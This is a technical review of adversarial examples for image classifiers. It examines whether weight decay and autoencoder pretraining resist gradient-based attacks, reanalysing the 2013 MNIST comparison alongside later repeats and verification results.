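# Autoencoder pretraining and weight regularisation as defences against adversarial examples

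## Adversarial examples, autoencoders and weight penalties

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. The classifiers are mostly neural networks that take the pixel values of an image and return one label from a fixed list. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, after finding that imperceptible changes to an image could turn a network's correct answer into an arbitrary wrong one. Researchers still treat the problem as unsolved; a March 2026 paper is titled *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*.

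Two of the many proposed defences take little extra effort because engineers often use them anyway, for other reasons. One is a penalty on large weights. The other is a stage of training in which part of the network learns to reconstruct its inputs, as an autoencoder, before or apart from learning the labels. The arguments for both predate most of the specialised defences.

### What counts as a small change

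The best-known adversarial example is an altered photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took an image that GoogLeNet, a Google image classifier, labelled correctly, and moved its pixel values up or down by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step in an 8-bit image file. The new image looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it a gibbon.

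Write $C(x)$ for the label that the classifier gives to an image $x$, a list of $n$ pixel values between 0 and 1, and suppose that it gives the correct label $y$. An adversarial example exists within the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ if there is a change $r$ such that

$$\|r\| \le \varepsilon, \qquad C(x+r) \ne y, \qquad x+r \in [0,1]^n .$$

The last condition keeps the result a valid image. A targeted attack requires $C(x+r)=l$ instead, where $l$ is a particular wrong label the attacker chooses.

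This condition gives two measures of robustness. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still gets right when every image is attacked at a fixed $\varepsilon$, while clean accuracy is the share it gets right on unaltered images. Minimum distortion is the smallest $r$ that causes an error on a given image. Szegedy and colleagues used minimum distortion. Finding the true minimum is hard in general, so they approximated it with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation routine.

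Either way the number means little until one knows the norm, that is, the rule for measuring the size of $r$. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, list the three in wide use:

- $L_0$: the number of pixels that change at all.
- $L_2$: ordinary Euclidean length, $\|r\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i r_i^2}$.
- $L_\infty$: the largest change to any single pixel, $\|r\|_\infty=\max_i |r_i|$.

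The $L_0$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ norms can rank the same two changes in opposite order. In an image of 784 pixels, turning one pixel from black to white has size 1 in all three norms. Shifting every pixel by 0.1 has an $L_0$ size of 784, an $L_2$ size of 2.8 and an $L_\infty$ size of 0.1, so it is the larger change by $L_0$ and $L_2$ but the smaller by $L_\infty$. Szegedy and colleagues used the root-mean-square change per pixel, which is the $L_2$ norm divided by $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of pixels. On that scale the uniform shift measures 0.1 and the single flipped pixel about 0.036. Readers therefore need to convert the figures before comparing papers that use different conventions. Carlini and Wagner add that no such metric matches human perception perfectly, and they leave the search for a better one to others.

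Most of the experiments use one of three image collections. MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels (784 in total). CIFAR-10 holds colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as aeroplane and frog. ImageNet, in its usual form, has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. MNIST results are the weakest guide to practice, because the images are nearly binary and a classifier can tolerate much larger changes to them than to photographs.

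### What the attacker knows and does

A threat model includes a budget, a norm and what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the classifier's architecture and all its weights. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines a black-box attack as one in which the attacker can only observe outputs. In a transfer attack, the attacker gets around that limit by building adversarial examples against a different model and trying them on the target. This often works, and Szegedy and colleagues saw some transfer even between networks that had no training images in common. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards body NIST (2025), uses the same categories.

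Carlini and Wagner assume white-box access. They call this assumption conservative and realistic, because someone who can only query a model can train a substitute and attack that. It is the sensible default for judging a defence, since a defence that works only while its weights stay secret offers weaker protection.

White-box attacks mostly run on gradients. Training computes how the loss $L(\theta,x,y)$, a measure of how wrong the network is, varies with the weights $\theta$, and changes the weights to lower it. An attacker computes how the same loss varies with the pixels and changes the pixels to raise it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does this in one step:

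$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

Every pixel moves by the full budget, up or down, whichever increases the loss.

Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why such a crude step works. If the output is $w^\top x$, a change $r$ shifts it by $w^\top r$. Under an $L_\infty$ budget, the worst choice is $r=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, which shifts the output by $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. With $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, this shift is $\varepsilon m n$, so it grows with the number of inputs even though the budget for each input is fixed. For example, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. If every weight has magnitude 0.01 and $\varepsilon=0.007$, the aligned change shifts the output by about 10.5. Changes of the same size with random signs would mostly cancel and typically shift it by about 0.03. Tolerance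 of random noise is therefore weak evidence of tolerance of an attack.

FGSM finds the worst change exactly for a linear classifier with two classes, but only approximates it for a deep network. The approximation is often good enough to cause errors. For example, at $\varepsilon=0.25$ on MNIST, a maxout network (a deep network whose units output the largest of several linear functions) misclassified 89.4% of the FGSM examples.

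Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step with a smaller stride $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $S$ is the set of allowed changes and $\Pi$ returns the result to the nearest allowed point. For an $L_\infty$ budget, this means clipping each pixel to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from many random points inside the budget, up to 100,000 for a single image, and the runs ended at very similar losses. They took this as evidence that other attacks relying on gradients would not do much better. However, they tested only certain networks, and the losses could vary more under a defence that distorts the gradients.

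The same authors put the standard specialised defence, adversarial training, into one formula: train on the worst allowed version of each image, found against the current weights, by solving

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{r\in S} L(\theta,x+r,y)\Big].$$

### Penalties on the weights

A weight penalty uses the same norms on a different object, the weights of the network. If $E_0(w)$ is the ordinary training loss, the penalised losses are

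$$E_{L2}(w)=E_0(w)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i w_i^2, \qquad E_{L1}(w)=E_0(w)+\lambda\sum_i |w_i|,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength. Under plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, the L2 version gives the update

$$w_i \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,w_i-\eta\,\frac{\partial E_0}{\partial w_i},$$

so each weight shrinks by a fixed proportion at every step unless the data push back. Hence the name weight decay. The L1 penalty pulls every weight towards zero by the same amount whatever its size, and so tends to leave many weights at exactly zero.

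$\lambda$ has no standard scale, so a value copied from one paper can give a much stronger or weaker penalty when used with another paper's formula. *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization* (Krogh and Hertz, 1991) uses the formula above, with its factor of one half. Szegedy and colleagues used $\lambda\sum_i w_i^2/k$, where $k$ is the number of units in the layer. For a layer of 400 units, their formula gives a penalty 200 times weaker for the same $\lambda$.

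The optimiser also matters. Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter showed in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2017) that adding an L2 term to the loss is equivalent to shrinking the weights directly for standard stochastic gradient descent, but not for adaptive methods such as Adam. Adam divides each gradient, including the penalty's contribution, by a running measure of its past size, so weights with large gradients shrink less than they would if the shrinkage were applied directly. Their variant AdamW applies the shrinkage separately. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) states that the equivalence also fails for gradient descent with momentum.

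Krogh and Hertz studied weight decay as a way to help networks do better on new data, not as a defence against attacks. They proved that, for a linear network, it removes components of the weights that the training examples do not determine and, at the right strength, keeps the network from fitting some of the noise in its targets. The link between weight decay and small input changes is nearly as old. In *Neural Smithing*, Reed and Marks (1999) explain that large weights cause sharp transitions in a network's units, and so large changes in output for small changes in input.

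Szegedy and colleagues made this precise with the Lipschitz constant, the most that a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. A layer that computes $\max(0,Wx+b)$ cannot stretch a change by more than $\|W\|$, the largest singular value of its weight matrix. A stack of $K$ such layers, with output $\phi(x)$, therefore satisfies

$$\|\phi(x+r)-\phi(x)\| \le \Big(\prod_{k=1}^{K}\|W_k\|\Big)\|r\| .$$

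Since $\|W\|$ is at most the square root of the sum of the squared weights, an L2 penalty limits every factor in the product. If the product is small compared with the gap between the two highest outputs, no small change to the input can alter the label.

A large product of the layer bounds does not prove that adversarial examples exist, and the product is very large for real networks. The bounds that Szegedy and colleagues computed for the eight layers of AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, multiply to about 790,000. The argument has a second gap, because the label depends on which output is largest, not on how large it is. A penalty that only scaled down all the outputs of a linear classifier by the same factor would lower its Lipschitz constant but leave every adversarial example unchanged. To help, the penalty must also change the direction of the weights.

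### Autoencoders and what they learn

An autoencoder has an encoder, which turns an image $x$ into a list of features $h=f(x)$, and a decoder, which turns the features back into an image $g(h)$. Training adjusts both parts, without using labels, to make the reconstruction error $\ell(x,g(f(x)))$ small, where $\ell$ is often the squared difference between the two images.

An autoencoder that simply copied its input would have zero error but learn nothing useful. Early autoencoders prevented this with a bottleneck, meaning they had fewer features than pixels. Later ones often have more features than pixels, so they need another way to prevent copying. The forms below differ in how they do this.

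| Form | Training objective, summed over the training images |
|---|---|
| Basic | $\ell(x,\,g(f(x)))$ |
| Sparse | $\ell(x,\,g(f(x)))+\lambda\sum_j \lvert h_j\rvert$ |
| Denoising | $\mathbb{E}_{\tilde x}\,\ell(x,\,g(f(\tilde x)))$, with $\tilde x$ a corrupted copy of $x$ |
| Contractive | $\ell(x,\,g(f(x)))+\lambda\,\lVert J_f(x)\rVert_F^2$ |
| Masked | $\sum_{i\in M}\lVert x_i-\hat x_i\rVert_2^2$, with $M$ the hidden patches and $\hat x_i$ the predicted ones |

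The sparse form allows only a few features to be active for any one image. The L1 term in the table is the simplest way to achieve this. The review *Representation Learning* (Yoshua Bengio, Aaron Courville and Pascal Vincent, 2012) also describes a penalty that pushes each feature's average activity towards a low target such as 0.05. The denoising form usually corrupts images by adding Gaussian noise or setting randomly chosen pixels to zero.

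The contractive form comes from Rifai, Muller and colleagues (2011), in *Learning invariant features through local space contraction*. $J_f(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of every feature with respect to every pixel. The penalty is the sum of their squares, so it directly penalises the features' sensitivity to the input. For a linear encoder, the derivatives are the weights, and the penalty becomes L2 weight decay. The penalty alone has a loophole like the one in the Lipschitz argument, because an encoder could shrink all its features while the decoder scaled them up again. Rifai and colleagues ruled this out by requiring the encoder and decoder to share the same weights.

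The masked autoencoder is the modern version. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) cut each image into 196 patches, hid 75% of them at random, and trained the network to predict the missing pixels, measuring error only on the hidden patches. They hid so many because a network can fill a few gaps by extending nearby lines and textures, but needs some representation of the whole object to fill in three-quarters of the image.

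The hope in every case is that a network learns the structure of the data by learning to reconstruct it. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2010), in *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?*, argue that this kind of pretraining confines the weights to regions that capture how images are distributed, and that it helps classification only to the extent that knowing this distribution helps predict the images' labels. Pretraining might also make the network more robust. Szegedy and colleagues pictured adversarial examples as lying in low-probability pockets near ordinary images, and features that follow the ways real images vary might ignore a change that no real image would show.

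There were reasons from the start to doubt that pretraining would help. Erhan and colleagues observe that it increases the magnitude of the weights, whereas a weight penalty is meant to reduce it. A denoising autoencoder is also trained on random corruption, which, as the linear calculation showed, hardly resembles an attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout classifier on images with uniform random noise, and it still misclassified 90.4% of FGSM examples, no better than without the noise. This result is only suggestive, because the model was a classifier and not an autoencoder. But they also state flatly that pretraining brings no significant reduction in vulnerability.

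### Three places for an autoencoder

Much of the disagreement about whether autoencoders help comes from treating three different designs as one.

In the first, the encoder $f$ is trained on reconstruction and then frozen, and a classifier is trained to predict labels from the features $f(x)$. Szegedy and colleagues built their MNIST autoencoder model this way, with a linear classifier on top of a sparse autoencoder of 400 units.

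Alternatively, the encoder can supply a classifier's starting weights. Rifai and colleagues discarded the decoder, added a new output layer to the trained encoder, and trained the whole network on the labels, a step called fine-tuning. Fine-tuning usually gives better clean accuracy than freezing the encoder. With a large image transformer on ImageNet, He and colleagues reached 84.9% after fine-tuning and 73.5% with a linear classifier on the frozen encoder, against 82.5% for training from scratch. But the ordinary classification loss has no term that encourages insensitivity, so fine-tuning can undo any insensitivity the encoder had acquired.

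The remaining design keeps the decoder and uses the autoencoder as a filter. The image passes through the encoder and decoder, and the classifier sees the reconstruction, so the label is $C(g(f(x)))$. Bengio, Courville and Vincent describe a denoising autoencoder's reconstruction as a nearby point of higher probability than the corrupted input, so if an attacker has moved an image into a region of low probability, the filter might move it back. The classifier needs no retraining.

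The design affects which training objective makes sense. Rifai and colleagues preferred their contractive penalty to denoising because it makes the features stable, and a classifier built on the encoder uses only those features. In a filter, the reconstruction needs to be stable, and the denoising objective trains for that more directly.

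## The 2013 comparison of weight decay and an autoencoder layer

Szegedy and colleagues tested both defences in the paper that gave adversarial examples their name. They trained six classifiers on MNIST, ran the same white-box attack on each, and recorded how far, on average, the attack had to move an image before the label changed. Three of the classifiers differ only in the strength of their weight decay, one takes its features from an autoencoder, and two are ordinary small networks. The paper is better known for discovering the problem, and ICLR (2024), the conference that published it, made it runner-up for its first Test of Time award for that work. Its MNIST tables are also an early direct measurement of the effect of each defence.

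### How the attack searches

The attacker wants the shortest change $r$ that gives an image $x$ a chosen wrong label $l$. Gradients are no help with the label itself, which stays the same until the image crosses a boundary and then jumps. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced the condition $C(x+r)=l$ with the classification loss for the wrong label, which falls smoothly as the network comes to favour $l$:

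$$\min_r\; c\,\|r\|_2 + L(\theta,x+r,l) \quad\text{subject to}\quad x+r\in[0,1]^n .$$

L-BFGS estimates the curvature of this function from its recent gradients, so it takes better steps than plain gradient descent. The box-constrained version also keeps every pixel between 0 and 1. The constant $c$ sets how heavily the function penalises distortion. If $c$ is too high, the best $r$ is short and the label stays correct, and if it is too low, the image gets the label $l$ but moves further than necessary. The attack solves the problem repeatedly with different values of $c$ (the "line search") and keeps the shortest $r$ that works.

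Anyone reproducing this needs to search for $c$ in the right direction, which depends on the term it multiplies. Szegedy and colleagues describe looking for the minimum $c$ that yields the label $l$, and Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, repeat the wording. But $c$ multiplies the distortion in the formula, so the search should find the largest value that still succeeds. Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, multiply the loss by the constant instead, so the lowest value that succeeds is the right one. Their program starts from a tiny constant and doubles it until the attack succeeds, then bisects between zero and that value, starting each run from the previous solution.

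The method needs a target label, and the average depends on which one the attacker picks. Carlini and Wagner report three versions of every targeted attack: one with a random wrong label, one with the easiest wrong label and one with the hardest. Szegedy and colleagues give no rule for choosing the label in their MNIST runs, and neither do Gu and Rigazio.

### Six models and their distortions

The distortion in the tables is the root-mean-square change per pixel, $d=\|r\|_2/\sqrt{n}$. An MNIST image has $n=784$ pixels, so multiplying $d$ by $\sqrt{784}=28$ gives the $L_2$ length of the perturbation. For the autoencoder model, this is $0.086\times 28\approx 2.4$. A perturbation of that length could shift every pixel by 0.086, or turn about six pixels from fully black to fully white.

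A softmax classifier in the table below is a linear model that computes one score per digit and turns the scores into probabilities. The sigmoid networks have two hidden layers whose units map their input to a value between 0 and 1. The last column gives the results of the conversion just described.

| Model | Hidden units | Weight decay $\lambda$ | Clean test error | Average minimum distortion | $L_2$ length |
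|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | none | 0.0001 | 7.4% | 0.062 | 1.7 |
| Softmax | none | 0.01 | 9.4% | 0.1 | 2.8 |
| Softmax | none | 1 | 20% | 0.14 | 3.9 |
| Sigmoid network | 100 and 100 | $10^{-5}$, $10^{-5}$, $10^{-6}$ | 1.64% | 0.058 | 1.6 |
| Sigmoid network | 200 and 200 | $10^{-5}$, $10^{-5}$, $10^{-6}$ | 1.54% | 0.065 | 1.8 |
| Softmax on a frozen sparse autoencoder | 400 | $10^{-6}$ | 1.9% | 0.086 | 2.4 |

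The attack brought every model down to 0% accuracy, and the distortions are averages over training images, not test images.

The softmax rows are easier to compare because only $\lambda$ changes. Raising it from 0.0001 to 0.01 increased the average adversarial perturbation by about 60% and lowered clean accuracy by two percentage points. Raising it to 1 more than doubled the original perturbation, but the classifier then got one test digit in five wrong. Szegedy and colleagues included this extreme case to test whether adversarial examples would still exist, and they did. For this layer of ten outputs, the equivalent values of $\lambda$ in Krogh and Hertz's formula are 0.00002, 0.002 and 0.2, a fifth as large.

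The classifier with the largest distortion in the table also has the highest error on clean images. Minimum distortion is informative only alongside that error, because a classifier that labelled every image "seven" would have no adversarial examples at any distance.

The average change of 0.14 reported for the softmax model with $\lambda=1$ is also hard to interpret because the model misclassified 21.2% of its training images before any attack. Carlini and Wagner point out that when the attacker may choose the easiest wrong label, an image the classifier already gets wrong needs no change. If Szegedy and colleagues counted the misclassified images as zeros, the average over the correctly classified images would be about 0.18. If they left them out, the average covers an easier set of images than the averages for the other models do.

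Of the three accurate models, the autoencoder model was the hardest to fool. Fooling it took 48% more distortion than fooling the smaller sigmoid network and 32% more than fooling the larger one. However, it misclassified 26 more of the 10,000 clean test images than the smaller network and 36 more than the larger one. It was both harder to fool and more accurate than the softmax model with the weakest weight decay.

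*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) also reports a high tolerance in MNIST classifiers. Perturbations have to be much longer than on CIFAR-10, and most of the adversarial examples lie in thin regions between the decision boundary and the limits of the valid pixel range. The conversion factor also differs between image collections. It is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, and about 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Applying the MNIST factor of 28 to photographs understates every $L_2$ distance.

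### Examples carried from one model to another

Szegedy and colleagues next tested the examples made against each model on the other five. The table below gives the error rates, with a row for each set of altered images and a column for each model tested. The first row gives each model's baseline error rate on unaltered training images, taken from their list of models. "AE" is the softmax classifier on the autoencoder, and the sigmoid networks are identified by their hidden layers.

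| Images | Distortion | Softmax 0.0001 | Softmax 0.01 | Softmax 1 | 100-100 | 200-200 | AE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0 | 6.7% | 10% | 21.2% | 0% | 0% | 0.57% |
| Made for softmax 0.0001 | 0.062 | 100% | 11.7% | 22.7% | 2% | 3.9% | 2.7% |
| Made for softmax 0.01 | 0.1 | 87.1% | 100% | 35.2% | 35.9% | 27.3% | 9.8% |
| Made for softmax 1 | 0.14 | 71.9% | 76.2% | 100% | 48.1% | 47% | 34.4% |
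| Made for 100-100 | 0.058 | 28.9% | 13.7% | 21.1% | 100% | 6.6% | 2% |
| Made for 200-200 | 0.065 | 38.2% | 14% | 23.8% | 20.3% | 100% | 2.7% |
| Made for AE | 0.086 | 23.4% | 16% | 24.8% | 9.4% | 6.6% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.1 | 5.0% | 10.1% | 18.3% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.3 | 15.6% | 11.3% | 22.7% | 5% | 4.3% | 3.1% |

The autoencoder model had the lowest error rate on four of the five sets of examples made for other models. The smaller sigmoid network did slightly better on the fifth set, which was made for the softmax model with the weakest decay. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the autoencoder version seemed the most resilient, though not immune. The softmax model with $\lambda=1$ also looks steady, but most of its errors were on images it had already misclassified before they were altered.

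Some rows are more severe tests than others. Examples made for a model with strong weight decay need bigger changes, because that model is harder to fool, and bigger changes transfer better. The autoencoder model's 34.4% error came from changes of 0.14, while the rates of 2% and 2.7% came from changes less than half that size. The percentages also mostly differ by multiples of about 0.4 points, as they would if each came from 256 images. If so, the gap between 2% and 2.7% is two images. Such a small sample would also explain why two of the softmax models did slightly better with light noise than on the full training set.

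The noise rows show how little of the damage comes from the size of the change alone. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is larger than the average attack on the autoencoder model, which measures 0.086, but the noise caused errors on 0.8% of images while the attack caused errors on all of them. As in the linear model, random changes mostly cancel. The noise has a total length of about 2.8 but a typical component of only 0.1 along any one direction, while the attack's full length of 2.4 lies along a single direction. Both sigmoid networks made no errors at the lower noise level, fewer than the autoencoder model, but were easier to attack.

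A further experiment casts doubt on low transfer rates as evidence of resistance. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained a 100-100 network on each. The second network misclassified 5.9% of the examples made for the first, which had an average distortion of 0.062. When they stretched the same changes to a distortion of 0.1, it misclassified 43%, while Gaussian noise of that size caused an error rate of 2.7%. An attack that stops at the shortest successful change leaves the image just across the first model's boundary, and a second model with a slightly different boundary will often still classify it correctly. An attacker who relies on transfer has no reason to stop there. Nobody stretched the examples shown to the autoencoder model in this way, so its error rates of 2% and 2.7% don't measure what it would withstand.

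### What else could explain the lead

In these tests, the attack always succeeded, but it had to make larger changes to fool the model built on an autoencoder than to fool the sigmoid networks. The results don't establish that learning to reconstruct images caused this difference, because the autoencoder model also differs from the sigmoid networks in several other ways.

The autoencoder network has one hidden layer of 400 units, while the two-layer networks have 100 or 200 units per layer. Width seems to matter somewhat, because going from 100 to 200 units per layer raised the distortion by 12% with everything else fixed. Depth may matter as well. Tabacof and Valle compared a linear MNIST classifier with a convolutional network (one that applies the same small filters across the whole image) and judged the linear classifier more robust, even though its test error was about 7.5%, compared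 with 0.8% for the convolutional network.

The models' nominal weight penalties differ, but this difference is a less likely explanation for the results. In Krogh and Hertz's formula, the penalties on the label-trained layers of all three models are between 1 × 10⁻⁷ and 2 × 10⁻⁷, which is almost no penalty. The sparsity penalty that shaped the autoencoder's features remains a possible explanation, because the comparison does not separate its effect from that of reconstruction.

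Because Szegedy and colleagues froze the encoder, their result does not apply to an encoder fine-tuned on labels. Freezing also kept the classifier from fitting the training set perfectly: it misclassified 0.57% of the images, while both sigmoid networks misclassified none. The distances were measured on training images, so its distances may differ from theirs only because it fitted those images less closely. Two controls would have settled much of this: a network of the same shape trained only on labels, and a softmax classifier on 400 frozen features not learned by an autoencoder.

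Chance is a less likely explanation for the autoencoder's lead of 0.021 over the larger sigmoid network, though Szegedy and colleagues report no spread over repeated training runs. The closest available estimate of that spread comes from two 100-100 networks trained on separate halves of the data, whose average distortions were 0.062 and 0.058. The autoencoder's lead is about five times that difference. Two networks are too few for a reliable estimate, but retraining the same six models would probably not eliminate a lead this large.

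The accuracy of the attack is harder to dismiss. Every distance in the table is an upper bound, because a better search might have found a shorter change. Szegedy and colleagues note that their method would be exact if the loss were convex, which holds for softmax classifiers and fails for networks with hidden layers. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, measured the slack. Their attack treats the classifier as linear near the current image, steps to the closest boundary of that linear model, and repeats until the label changes. They compared it with the L-BFGS attack on four networks, dividing the length of each change by the length of the image:

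| Network | DeepFool | L-BFGS | Excess of L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11 | 0.12 | 9% |
| LeNet (convolutional), MNIST | 0.20 | 0.25 | 25% |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.024 | 4% |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.039 | 30% |

A constant excess would not bias a comparison between models, but this one ranges from 4% to 30% depending on the network. The autoencoder's lead over the larger sigmoid network is 32%, and most of that could come from the attack if L-BFGS worked poorly on the autoencoder model and well on the sigmoid networks. There is no particular evidence of this, but only a second, stronger attack on the same models could rule it out.

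### The 2014 baseline

Gu and Rigazio repeated part of the comparison a year later, as the starting point for their own defences. Their undefended models had the same layer sizes, with rectified linear units (ReLU, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged) in the two fully connected networks. All layers except convolutional ones had a weight decay of 0.001. The autoencoder model again had a higher average distortion than the fully connected networks, with 0.098 at 2.0% test error, against 0.084 at 1.77% and 0.087 at 1.65%. Its lead over them was 17% and 13%, much smaller than the 48% and 32% that Szegedy and colleagues had found.

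The autoencoder model's lead shrank because its distortion rose by only 14% from one paper to the next, while the distortions of the fully connected networks rose by 45% and 34%. Possible reasons include the change of activation function, the stronger weight decay and a simpler attack. Instead of searching for $c$ on every image, Gu and Rigazio chose one value per model, set so that at least 99% of the altered images fooled it. That value has to be low enough for the images that are hardest to turn into adversarial examples, so it distorts the easier ones more than necessary. This raises the average distortion by an amount that can differ between models.

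Gu and Rigazio define distortion as $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i^2$, but they almost certainly took the square root and omitted it from the formula. Taken literally, the formula would make 0.084 a mean squared change, equal to a root-mean-square change of 0.29 and an $L_2$ length of 8.1. The root-mean-square brightness of an MNIST image is about 0.33, so the change would have been nearly as large as the digit itself, yet they describe the distortions as small.

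In *Persistent Classification*, Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues (2024) recreated most of the 2013 models with ReLU units and attacked them with L-BFGS. They explicitly defined distortion as the $L_2$ norm divided by $\sqrt{n}$. The distortions for their two fully connected networks were almost the same as those for Gu and Rigazio's. They did not include an autoencoder.

| Model | Szegedy and colleagues | Gu and Rigazio | Bell and colleagues |
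|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, $\lambda=0.0001$ | 0.062 | – | 0.123 |
| Softmax, $\lambda=0.01$ | 0.1 | – | 0.178 |
| Softmax, $\lambda=1$ | 0.14 | – | 0.278 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 | 0.058 | 0.084 | 0.086 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 | 0.065 | 0.087 | 0.087 |
| Softmax on an autoencoder | 0.086 | 0.098 | – |
| Convolutional network | – | 0.095 | 0.09 to 0.12 |

The softmax rows show why levels should not be compared across papers. With the weakest decay, the 2013 and 2024 models have nearly the same test error, 7.4% and 7.9%, yet the reported distances differ by a factor of two. The most likely cause is a difference in the attack, such as the choice of target label, though the penalty formulas also differ. Sampling does not explain the gap, because the doctoral thesis *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (Bell, 2024) reports a mean of 0.089 over 900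 attacks on a network with two hidden layers of 200 units, close to the 0.087 in the table.

Ratios within one paper are safer to compare. Going from the weakest to the strongest weight decay penalty on the softmax classifier multiplied the distance by 2.3 in both 2013 and the 2024 recreation. The autoencoder's advantage has been measured only twice, and the second measurement is less than half the first. If Gu and Rigazio meant their formula literally, the advantage is even smaller, at 8% and 6% in root-mean-square terms.

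The convolutional network in the 2013 paper weakens this evidence for choosing an autoencoder layer. It was trained on labels alone and reached a distortion of 0.095, within about 3% of the autoencoder model's. Its clean test error was 0.90%, less than half the autoencoder model's.

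## What an attack can and cannot show about robustness

Every distance in the 2013 comparison and its later repeats is the length of a change that some attack found, and a shorter one may have existed. Write $\delta^*(x)$ for the true minimum distortion of an image $x$ with correct label $y$:

$$\delta^*(x)=\min\{\,\|r\| : C(x+r)\ne y,\; x+r\in[0,1]^n\,\}.$$

If an attack finds a change $r$ that makes the classifier err on an image $x$, then $\|r\|$ is an upper bound on $\delta^*(x)$. If the attack finds nothing within a budget $\varepsilon$, this does not establish a lower bound, because the search may have missed an adversarial example. A lower bound requires a certificate, which is a proof that no change within $\varepsilon$ alters the label of that particular image.

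The share of test images still classified correctly after an attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and the share certified as robust is a lower bound. If 52% of images are still classified correctly after an attack and 38% are certified, robust accuracy is between 38% and 52%. Useful lower bounds are rarely available for large networks, so most published figures for robust accuracy are only upper bounds.

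One working attack is enough to show that a defence can fail, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, whereas the defence's designer has to show that no attack works.

### How far a strong attack overshoots

On a small enough network, we can compute the smallest distortion that produces an adversarial example and compare it with what an attack finds. Carlini, Katz and colleagues did this in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) using Reluplex, a program that either proves that no adversarial example lies within a given distance of an image or returns one. They searched between zero and the distance of an example found by the Carlini-Wagner attack, a strong iterative method that minimises the distortion plus a penalty for not yet reaching the target label. Each run of Reluplex tested a distance inside this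 range and narrowed the range, until its ends were less than 0.001 apart.

Because proofs are slow, the network had fewer than 100 hidden units, though it still classified 97% of MNIST digits correctly. Carlini and colleagues ran 90 searches, one for each of nine wrong target labels on each of ten images, and repeated them on an adversarially trained copy of the network. They used two norms, $L_\infty$ and $L_1$ (the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels).

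| Network | Norm | Searches finished | Attack's average distance | True average minimum | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $L_\infty$ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained | $L_\infty$ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained | $L_1$ | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Only six searches finished for the standard network under $L_1$, too few to use.

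The average gap was only 6% to 12%, but in many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% below the attack's distance. For one image of a nine on the adversarially trained network, it was 21% to 47% below, depending on the target label. The attack had followed the gradient away from the nearest adversarial example and settled in a local minimum, and random starting steps did not help much. The finished searches may also overstate how close the attack gets to the true minimum. On the standard network under $L_\infty$, the attack's average distance was 0.042 for the finished searches but 0.063 for all 90, so images that were harder to attack are underrepresented.

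Comparisons between models can still be accurate when the attack overshoots in this way. On the 35 searches that finished for both networks under $L_\infty$, adversarial training raised the true average minimum from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The attack alone gave estimates of 0.042 and 0.18, a factor of 4.3. The ratio was almost right because both estimates were too high by a similar proportion. The autoencoder model's lead of 13% to 17% in Gu and Rigazio's repeat is less certain, because it is about as large as the average overshoot here.

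The averages also do not show that in 7 of the 35 searches, adversarial training brought the nearest adversarial example closer, by an average of 12.8%.

An attack can also miss adversarial examples, however long it runs. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks to misclassify inputs chosen in advance and to resist attack everywhere else. They then attacked each network with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, and with PGD from 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each. Of the 260 planted examples, 206 escaped both attacks. In the two networks they examined more closely, the planted examples lay on average only 0.00026 and 0.00073 past the decision boundary, with perturbation budgets of 0.5 and 0.2 respectively. The experiment does not show how common such hidden errors are in practice, because the inputs were synthetic, with at most 75 values, and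 networks are not ordinarily trained to have them.

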